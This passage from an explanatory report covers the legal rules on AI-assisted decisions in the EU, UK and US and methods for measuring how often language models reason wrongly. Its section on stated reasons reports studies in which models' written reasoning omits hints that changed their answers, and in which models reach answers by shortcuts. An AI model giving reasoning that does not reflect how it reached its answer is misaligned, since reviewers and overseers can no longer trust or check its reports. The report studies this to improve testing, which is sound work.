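The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay is meant to give policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. European standards bodies are writing "harmonised standards" for the Act, which the Commission originally wanted by April 2025. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without such a standard, each provider has to defend its own reading of "appropriate".

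The standards, once finished, may not set a required error rate either, because they have to cover both exam marking and credit scoring, and it would be odd to require the same rate for both. They could still make declared accuracy figures comparable by specifying how to measure accuracy and on which cases.

### When a signature counts as a human decision

The GDPR already applies to organisations that use personal data to make decisions about people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. An organisation can automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and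 contest the decision.

Article 22 doesn't set a required level of accuracy. A recital calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures to minimise the risk of errors. Recitals help to interpret the regulation but aren't binding on their own.

Whether the rule applies to an office where officers sign every draft depends on the word "solely". In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that whoever carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If staff routinely apply the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated, even if they sign it.

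The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. After a lender refused an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made.

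A language model's draft resembles such a score. If benefits officers sign almost everything the drafts recommend, a claimant could argue that the draft is the decision. Courts might disagree, because SCHUFA was a separate company selling scores to others, and the judgment does not specify how much reliance on a score makes it the decision.

A high rate of agreement would be weak evidence of whether officers review the model's drafts attentively. If the model is right 98% of the time, attentive officers should accept about 98 of every 100 drafts, while inattentive officers will accept all 100. The two groups differ only in whether they catch the two or so wrong drafts, and neither Article 22 nor the judgment requires the office to check this.

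The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British organisation may let a machine make most of its significant decisions alone, though the limits are tighter when decisions use sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. These safeguards work only for people who suspect a mistake, and a borrower who believes a plausible but wrong explanation has little reason to use them.

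California's privacy regulations are more specific about what the reviewer must do. They cover significant decisions by larger businesses in areas such as lending, housing and employment, including dismissal. Businesses already using automated technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. For human involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyse the output together with any other relevant information. A reviewer who reads only the draft does not meet these requirements. If the regulations covered federal agencies, the rater in the blood-pressure case who appears to have looked only at the summary sheet would not meet them either.

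### Clinical decision support in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that legally counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded from this category some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about patients. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting split between "device" software and "non-device" software, which is exempt from device regulation.

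To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support a professional rather than a patient. The maker must also intend it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition replaces the regulator's check with the clinician's. If a product meets all the conditions, its maker does not have to show the FDA how often the product is wrong. Catching errors then depends heavily on whether doctors can tell from the accompanying explanation that a recommendation is wrong.

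The current guidance is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued it on 6 January and again on 29 January, as its staff noted at a public briefing (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The guidance contains only recommendations, but the conditions are binding because they come from the statute.

The FDA recommends that software makers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should present each of its recommendations with the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or corrupted data. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. It also shows how the patient's details match the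 criteria in clinical guidelines, so a doctor who knows the guidelines can check each match.

A language model can write an explanation in the same form, but the explanation can be clear and look complete even when the model's inference is wrong, and the format does not help the doctor notice the error. The warning about missing data also covers only information that the designers expected. It would not alert the doctor to an old letter about a drug reaction that the software had read but left out of its reasoning.

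The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may qualify, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours does not.

The agency explains this by pointing to automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. The only support it cites is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The claim is plausible, but the agency considers only how urgent the task is, not how much time the clinician has. A doctor with forty appointments a day may spend no more than a minute on a non-urgent recommendation.

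In its 2026 guidance, the FDA is more lenient towards software that gives a single answer. Such software still counts as a device, because giving a specific diagnosis or treatment goes beyond supporting the professional's judgement. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. Its examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic, and one that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

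This is sensible when there is only one good option, since adding bad ones to the list doesn't help. But the software may be wrong about the alternatives. If it misses a symptom and rules out the correct diagnosis, the doctor sees one recommendation and no list that might remind her of the other disease. Makers who rely on this policy should therefore test cases in which the software gives a single answer but a second one was possible.

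The guidance sets no maximum error rate and no minimum share of errors that users must catch. It says developers may need usability testing to check whether their product allows independent review. A test in which doctors only report that they understood the explanation would show little about whether they can spot a bad one.

Generative AI products that remain devices may soon face different tests. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published proposals for these products in a discussion paper, with comments due by 19 October. The agency is considering a competency assessment loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. Developers would run benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, explains that exhaustive testing may be impractical for such systems. The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty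 before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, including clinician reviews of a sample of outputs.

### AI evidence in drug submissions

The FDA is more demanding when a drug company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, is a draft from January 2025, and the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed that version in mid-2026. Like the guidance on clinical software, the framework contains recommendations.

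The company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then assesses the risk from model influence (how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong decision would be). The company plans tests to match the risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

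The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In a clinical trial, a model's output alone determines which participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In a factory, a model checks images of vials to see whether each contains the right volume. A wrong volume would also be serious, but staff independently measure a sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the overall risk medium.

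In the factory, the staff measure the vials themselves instead of just approving the model's report. A benefits officer who works through the file before seeing the draft provides comparable evidence, but one who reads only the draft does not. An office that borrows this framework should give credit for the first kind of check and little for the second.

For high-risk models, the FDA wants stricter performance criteria and a fuller description of them. Companies should report every performance estimate with a confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have affected the result, and should test on data not used to develop the model. The draft doesn't set values for the criteria, but the FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk and the test plan with it early. This allows someone outside the company to object to a lenient figure before testing begins, which most of the other rules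 described here don't provide for.

The draft doesn't cover AI that only helps write a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Older manufacturing rules may still apply to AI-written documents. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to generate product specifications, procedures and control records. Investigators found gaps in its process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The company's representatives reportedly said they hadn't known about the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them.

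The FDA held the manufacturer responsible for this error of omission under rules that apply whether a person or a program wrote the documents.

### Model risk guidance for US banks

From 2011, the supervisory guidance on model risk for US banks was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the two other federal banking agencies issued the same text. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving".

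The guidance thus covers a statistical formula that scores borrowers but not a language model that drafts an assessment of the same borrowers. This is unfortunate, because the guidance contains some of the best advice on finding bad reasoning. Under the guidance, validators should examine a model's "conceptual soundness", including its design and assumptions, as well as compare its predictions with later outcomes. A validator who followed this advice would question the method behind the toy shop's sales estimate.

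The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed. A junior loan officer who checks AI drafts may know the business well but lack the standing to get a faulty prompt corrected.

The Federal Reserve's guidance sets no accuracy level, even for the models it covers, and refers instead to performance thresholds that the bank has set. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

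In the footnote that excludes generative AI, regulators also tell banks to let their general risk management guide the controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise concludes that these tools remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. But the details are missing, and an opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must work out many AI problems themselves, above all with agents.

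More specific advice may follow. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. That request was still planned as of 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Meanwhile, a bank can voluntarily follow the advice on conceptual soundness and effective challenge for its language models.

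US equal-credit rules also require a lender that refuses credit to a consumer to give the specific principal reasons, or tell the consumer how to obtain them, whatever technology the lender used. These reasons may help the consumer find a wrong fact, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, but they are less useful for finding a wrong inference. For example, "insufficient income" can be the lender's true and specific reason even if the income estimate came from an unsuitable method.

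### Courts, health insurers and voluntary standards

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Sanctions have since become harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers for invented citations and disqualified them from the case. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

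Rule 11 is much less strict about reasoning. It allows any legal argument that existing law supports, and "nonfrivolous" arguments for changing the law. A lawyer can therefore file a weak inference from real cases without fear of sanctions, and the other side has to expose it. This works tolerably in court because opposing lawyers are paid to look for such flaws, but a benefits claimant's file rarely has a reader looking for them.

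Professional duties may require more than Rule 11. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers that how much they need to verify independently depends on the AI tool and the task. It sets no error rate, and neither do the other rules and standards in this table.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks of the system | What it asks of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Lawyers and others who file papers in US federal civil cases | Nothing | Reasonable inquiry before filing |
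| Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, published for comment in August 2025 | Nobody unless adopted; it would bind parties who offer machine-generated evidence without an expert | The same reliability as expert testimony, with sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied | The judge decides whether the evidence qualifies |
| Arizona HB 2175, in effect from July 2026 | Health insurers | Nothing | A medical director individually reviews denials based on medical necessity and uses independent judgement |
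| AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST (2023) | Nobody; it is voluntary | Testing and documentation of validity, reliability and other qualities | Defined roles and responsibilities for oversight |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that adopt it or promise to follow it | A managed process for assessing and treating AI risks | Competent staff, internal audits and management review |

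The proposed evidence rule would adopt the test that US courts apply to expert witnesses. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges may consider a method's known or potential error rate, but the Supreme Court set no maximum. Even so, a party that had never measured its system's error rate would have to explain why.

The Arizona law protects patients against wrongful denials by requiring individual review of each denial. This makes sense where a wrong denial is the greater danger. Insurers also have a reason to check for wrongful approvals, because the law does not require individual review of approvals.

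An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a functioning management system, which may include good procedures for setting and checking error limits, but it is not evidence that any particular model's drafts are accurate. NIST states that its framework doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

### Who chooses the number

No rule described above sets a maximum rate of undetected errors for AI-assisted decisions, but the law can set numerical limits. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 work to fixed bands of failure probability, and US federal law attaches financial consequences to each state's measured rate of payment errors in food assistance. The food assistance limit applies however a state makes its decisions, so officials don't need to agree on what counts as AI.

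Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a single maximum error rate for all uses. A 1% error rate might be excellent for sorting complaints but intolerable for deciding asylum claims. A limit based on last year's models might also discourage offices from asking for better ones, since a supplier that meets the legal minimum has little reason to go further. The limit's value also depends on how errors are measured, because an agency that measures them by counting complaints will meet almost any limit.

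A requirement that says only "appropriate" leaves the choice of threshold to providers, who save money if it is lenient. A provider will be tempted to set the threshold just below what its system already achieves, and a regulator will find it hard to prove that a 5% threshold was inappropriate if nobody has written down what harm an error would cause. Requiring providers to define thresholds before testing, as Article 9 of the AI Act does, reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it, because a provider usually knows roughly how well its system performs.

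An office can record its limit before it sees any test results, along with the losses it counted and the name of the person who accepted them. If a claimant later sues, a judge can assess the reasoning behind the limit. Without such a record, the office has to come up with a definition of "appropriate" after the harm has occurred, when nobody is likely to believe it.

### Does mandatory oversight protect weak systems?

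Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring human review can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. It also shifts blame to that person from the people who chose the system.

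A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A ministry is considering a model that errs in 10% of drafts and flags none of its errors. The ministry would never let such a system decide alone, but the law requires a reviewer. The ministry assumes that reviewers will catch 90% of the errors, so it expects errors to escape in 1% of drafts and approves the system. If reviewers catch only 30%, errors escape in 7% of drafts. The review requirement has made it easier to approve a system that the ministry would otherwise have rejected.

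The officials who defended the blood-pressure program on the grounds that it never made final decisions gave the kind of answer Green describes.

Defenders of oversight can reply that it does more than catch errors. A person can listen to a claimant, give reasons, make an exception the rules allow, and answer for the result. The AI Act also requires testing the system and declaring its accuracy, so it doesn't rely on reviewers alone. And if lawmakers abolished the oversight requirement, some offices would keep the same weak models and dismiss the reviewers, so the errors that people now catch would get through too.

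The reply is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but not to assume that the person will catch 90% of the errors. Green's own proposal allows for this distinction. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review before deployment. None of the rules above contains a general requirement for such evidence, but an approver can require it. Until someone has measured the catch rate, the approver can set *d* to zero and ask whether the system would still be acceptable.

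## Testing how often the system reasons wrongly

If an approver assumes reviewers will catch no errors, approval depends mainly on the draft error rate *q*. A vendor's benchmark score is a poor guide to *q* because the vendor tested different cases with different instructions, so the office has to measure *q* on its own files.

In the basic test, staff draw past cases at random, experts settle the right decision for each one, the model drafts a decision for each, and graders count the wrong drafts. Carelessness at any of these steps can make the system look much better or much worse than it is.

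### Choosing the cases

A benefits agency should pick its test claims with a random number generator, because people who choose "typical" claims tend to leave out the confusing ones. Each file should contain only what the officer had on the day of the decision, because the model can copy the answer from a later appeal ruling if one is left in the file.

Published cases carry a similar risk, since the model may have read the outcome during training. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on free-speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards, because models had memorised famous older ones in early experiments. Roughly half of the cases could still have been in the training data, which ran to August 2025. Confidential benefit files are less likely to have been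 in a model's training data.

A purely random sample may contain too few rare cases. Suppose 10% of an agency's claims involve seasonal work, so that a random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of them. The agency could instead draw 200 seasonal claims and 200 ordinary ones. If the model gets 30 of the seasonal claims wrong (15%) and 4 of the ordinary ones (2%), the agency has to weight the two rates by how common the claims are:

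*q* = 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.3%

Dividing the 34 errors by 400 claims would give 8.5%, which is far too high.

Hard cases need this extra attention because success on easy cases doesn't carry over to them. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares language models with physicians on an examination in prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on matching questions, which mostly test recall. On questions that described a patient, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind the chief physician.

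### Settling the right answers

At least two experts should decide each case from the evidence before they see the model's draft, and a third should settle any disagreements. An expert who reads the draft first may adopt its conclusion, and the agency would then be grading the model against its own answers.

Some cases have several acceptable decisions, and the answer key should list them all. Otherwise, acceptable decisions can be counted as errors, as in *MedUPS* (2026), a test based on uncommon medical cases. The tested model matched the recorded answer on only 58.7% of questions about what to do next. Another language model sorted the failures and classed roughly three-quarters of them as disagreements about which of several defensible steps the doctors took first. Across all questions, it classed only 2.0% of the answers as clinically wrong. The true figure may be higher, because the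 sorting model was instructed not to call a failure a clinical error when in doubt, and no clinician checked the result.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined questions that a leading model had apparently failed. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they attributed only 4 of 152 apparent errors to the model. They attributed the other 148 to flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6*P*/18. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, corrections raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the higher score covers only the 116 of 202 questions that remained.

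On all four of these benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This saves expert time, but it finds only the answer-key errors that counted against the model. If the key is wrong and the model makes the same mistake, its answer is marked correct and nobody rechecks the question. An agency should therefore also recheck a random sample of the drafts it marked as correct.

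Errors in a test's answer key limit how low an error rate the test can confirm. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, even a perfect model will seem to err in about 2% of cases, so the agency cannot find out whether the system meets a limit of 0.5%.

### Grading the steps as well as the answer

Suppose a bank tests a model on 400 loan files and grades the conclusion and the reasoning of each draft separately:

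| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 352 | 36 |
| Wrong conclusion | 2 | 10 |

The draft error rate, *q*, is 12 out of 400, or 3%, but 46 drafts (11.5%) contain unsound reasoning. In 36 of those 46, the flaw happened to do no harm, as when the toy shop's owner had savings. The same kinds of flaws could cause errors with next year's borrowers and raise *q* well above 3%.

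In the two drafts with sound reasoning and a wrong conclusion, the model may have analysed the file correctly and then recommended the opposite of what its analysis supported. CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, made a similar mistake. It correctly calculated how much stock a shop should order, then made needless adjustments for risk that produced a worse figure. Graders should therefore check that the conclusion follows from the working.

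To grade the reasoning, an expert divides the draft into steps and checks whether the file supports each step's facts and whether each step follows from the earlier ones. This won't expose omissions, such as the unmentioned tax debt, so the experts who determine the right decision should also list in advance the considerations that any sound draft must address.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, list errors that can occur in a reasoning step. The model may reverse a condition, misread what an argument concludes, break a rule stated in the text, or claim more than the evidence supports. Other errors concern facts, such as attaching a true figure to the wrong person or overlooking information that is present. Annotators applied the list to 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning by ten models. Of the pieces with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer, so grading only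 the answers would have missed their errors. The share may be quite different in ordinary work, because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose reasoning that AI judges had disagreed about.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers that models reached by guessing, searching or other shortcuts on hard science problems. An automatic detector found shortcuts in 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. A buyer who compared only the answers would rank GPT-5.5 above Kimi K3 (48.1% against 46.9% correct), but Kimi K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0% after Ren and colleagues removed the answers reached by shortcuts.

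These percentages are rough. When experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without knowing the detector's verdict, the detector had found only 61% of the shortcuts they identified. The published rates also imply that the experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged to be legitimate.

Ren and colleagues also count more methods as shortcuts than an office needs to. One problem was to find six consecutive primes with a given product. A model estimated their size and tried nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory, but the multiplication proves the answer, so a bank would have no reason to object to the method. An office should fail reasoning that gives no good grounds for the conclusion, and accept sound reasoning even if it differs from the expert's.

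### How much the answer reveals about the reasoning

In their human rights cases, Raina and colleagues had law students grade how fully GPT-5.4 analysed each legal step. The grades had almost no correlation with whether the model correctly predicted the Court's decision (*r* = 0.08), though 22 cases are too few to rule out a modest one. The model was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on its instructions, but always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%. An agency should therefore compare its results with the score from always giving the most common answer.

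Other tests have found a much closer link between correct answers and sound reasoning. *AGORA* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of all 413 correct runs by two leading models on questions about workplace documents found no sign that either model had looked up the answer or skipped the intended reasoning. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the scores for diagnosis and reasoning differed by less than three points in all 3,033 combinations of case and model.

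Part of the explanation may be that some right answers are easier to guess than others. A growth rate computed from several tables is almost impossible to guess, but the question of whether a court finds a violation has only two possible answers. Many office decisions are also a choice between two options, approving and refusing, so grading only their conclusions is likely to miss a good deal of bad reasoning.

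### How strictly to grade

The measured error rate can change tenfold depending on what counts as a reasoning error. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluates 1,469 outputs from a system used in African primary care. Of these, 24 (1.6%) had major reasoning gaps or misleading information, such as a missing pregnancy test for a young woman with abdominal pain. Another 15% had incomplete reasoning about the possible diagnoses. An approver who doesn't decide before testing which of these count as failures can later choose the definition that gives the rate they want.

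Several published schemes for scoring reasoning could serve as a starting point. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, four kidney specialists independently scored nine reasoning steps from 0 to 2, without knowing which model had produced them. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests a five-point scale, with the lowest mark for errors that invalidate the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment. In *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a stricter test on environmental penalties, an answer passes only if the penalty and every key step are right. That rule suits an agency whose rules prescribe the steps, but it would be too rigid for a medical diagnosis.

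Grading by hand is slow, but a model used instead can miss most of the flawed steps. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, an AI judge flagged 15 steps in correct answers, and an expert confirmed only 7 as errors. Together with an automatic arithmetic check, the judge found 36% of the flawed steps in those answers. An office that relied on such a judge would seriously underestimate how much unsound reasoning its system produces. Graders may also disagree about exactly which step is at fault. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), independent AI readers of 20 failed runs mostly agreed on what had gone wrong but were imprecise about where.

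### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

Step-level grading assesses the text of a draft, which may not describe the computation that produced the conclusion. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, but the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) still describes written reasoning as occasionally unfaithful to the model's internal computation.

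*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model had to give only final answers to mathematics problems, with no working. The right answer was among the model's 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set, and for 83% of problems where the model's usual solution contained an unexplained leap to the right result. Allowing 64 candidates is a lenient test, but the model may sometimes have had the answer before it wrote the steps that supposedly led there.

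The office may not even see all the text. For each human rights case, GPT-5.4 generated on average between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens (short pieces of text) of internal reasoning, which OpenAI charged for but did not disclose. Under one set of instructions, half of the summaries meant to describe this reasoning were empty.

Pham and colleagues distinguish between a step that the source supports and a step that reflects how the model reached its answer. An expert can check the first by reading the draft and the file, but cannot check the second that way. This limits the inpatient study, which concludes from the close match between diagnosis and reasoning scores that the models were not just matching patterns. A model that picked a diagnosis first and then wrote a good justification would produce the same match.

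The draft's reasoning is still worth grading, because reviewers and claimants will rely on it. But a well-argued draft is weak evidence that the model will handle the next case correctly. Testers have to change the facts to find out which ones affect the conclusion. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes two such tests. One hides the evidence the model cited to see whether the prediction changes, and the other keeps only that evidence to see whether the prediction stays the same.

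A bank could relabel the toy shop's November and December sales as May and June. The estimate for the whole year should then rise, because Christmas is still to come. If the estimate stays the same, the months had no effect on it, even if the draft discusses seasonal trade sensibly.

### Running the same case again

A language model can produce different drafts from the same file. If the model gets a case wrong in one run out of five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while five runs will reveal it about 67% of the time.

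Rabanser and colleagues studied this kind of variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

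They ran every task five times. They also tried five rewordings of the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random, and after each task they asked the agent how confident it was. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost about the same |
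| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration (whether answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time), discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

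The formula for outcome consistency is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task. A task solved 80% of the time, or in four runs out of five, contributes (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. One solved three times out of five contributes only 0.04. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, but so does one that it always fails, so the metric means little without the accuracy beside it. Five runs also give a flattering picture, because a task whose outcome was a coin toss would score 0.2 on average when it ought to score 0.

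Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the two years of model releases. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

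Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording an instruction still changed the results, much more for some models than for others. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Discrimination matters if an office wants to withhold low-confidence answers. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

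Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one set of supporting software on each. A language model judged the safety violations, and the choice of metrics was partly subjective. Where possible, they ran the models at their least random setting, which may make the models look more reliable than they are in normal use. The tasks were not professional decisions, so a hospital or bank can use the method, but the scores don't apply to its own decisions.

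### Rewording the request

An office should test the system with the wording its staff will use. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models six scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. When the request was framed as academic scrutiny, 91.7% to 100% of responses included a warning against inferring a cause. When the request was for practical advice about the same data, 6.7% to 18.3% did. If the models were then asked to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the warning returned in at least 71.4% of cases.

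The practical request changed the output asked for as well as the wording, so some of the drop may reflect models answering the question they were given. Either way, the danger for an office is that a test that asks "Does this evidence justify refusal?" may give a much lower error rate than staff will get when they type "Draft a refusal with reasons".

### Longer tasks and higher success rates

The research organisation METR estimates how much shorter tasks must be for a model to meet a higher standard of reliability. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and record which ones a model completes. They then fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time each task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

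*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published by METR in March 2025, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans about 59 minutes, and an 80% success rate on tasks that take them about 15 minutes. Newer models manage far longer tasks, so these figures don't reflect what is possible today. But they show how steeply the usable task length can fall when the required success rate rises, since going from 50% to 80% cut it to a quarter.

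Extending the same curve to a success rate of 99% gives tasks that take a person about 40 seconds. That figure is unreliable, because it lies far outside the range METR measured and a few faulty tasks would change it completely. But a buyer who hears that a model can do "hour-long tasks" should ask at what success rate, because the 50% horizon is of little use in judging whether a model makes no more than one error in a hundred.

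### How many cases are enough

If a model errs in a share *q* of drafts, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, that chance falls just below 5% at 299 cases. An office that finds no errors in 299 cases can therefore claim with 95% confidence that *q* is below 1%. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean cases is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

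The 95% means that a system that errs in 1% of drafts or more will pass the test at most one time in twenty. If a vendor keeps submitting slightly altered versions of a bad system, one of them may well pass by luck.

A single error makes the requirement much harder to meet:

| Limit on *q* | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.85% | 352 | 558 |
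| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The middle row uses the threshold from Lijo's example, below which checking drafts takes more time than it saves. An office that finds one error in 299 cases can claim only that *q* is below about 1.6%.

The office might then decide to test another 174 cases and approve the system if none has an error, since that would be one error in 473 cases. But this gives the system a second chance to pass, so a system that errs in exactly 1% of drafts would now pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The office should decide how many cases to test and how many errors to accept before the test begins.

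The test also rejects many good systems. One that errs in 0.5% of drafts, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. Even a system that errs in 0.1% of drafts fails about one time in four. A larger test that allows a few errors is more likely to pass good systems and no more likely to pass bad ones, but it takes more expert time.

### When the cases are not independent

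All of these numbers hold only if each case is a separate random draw from the office's work. Running 60 claims five times each produces 300 drafts from only 60 claims. If all the drafts are right, the upper limit on *q* is 4.9%, not 1%.

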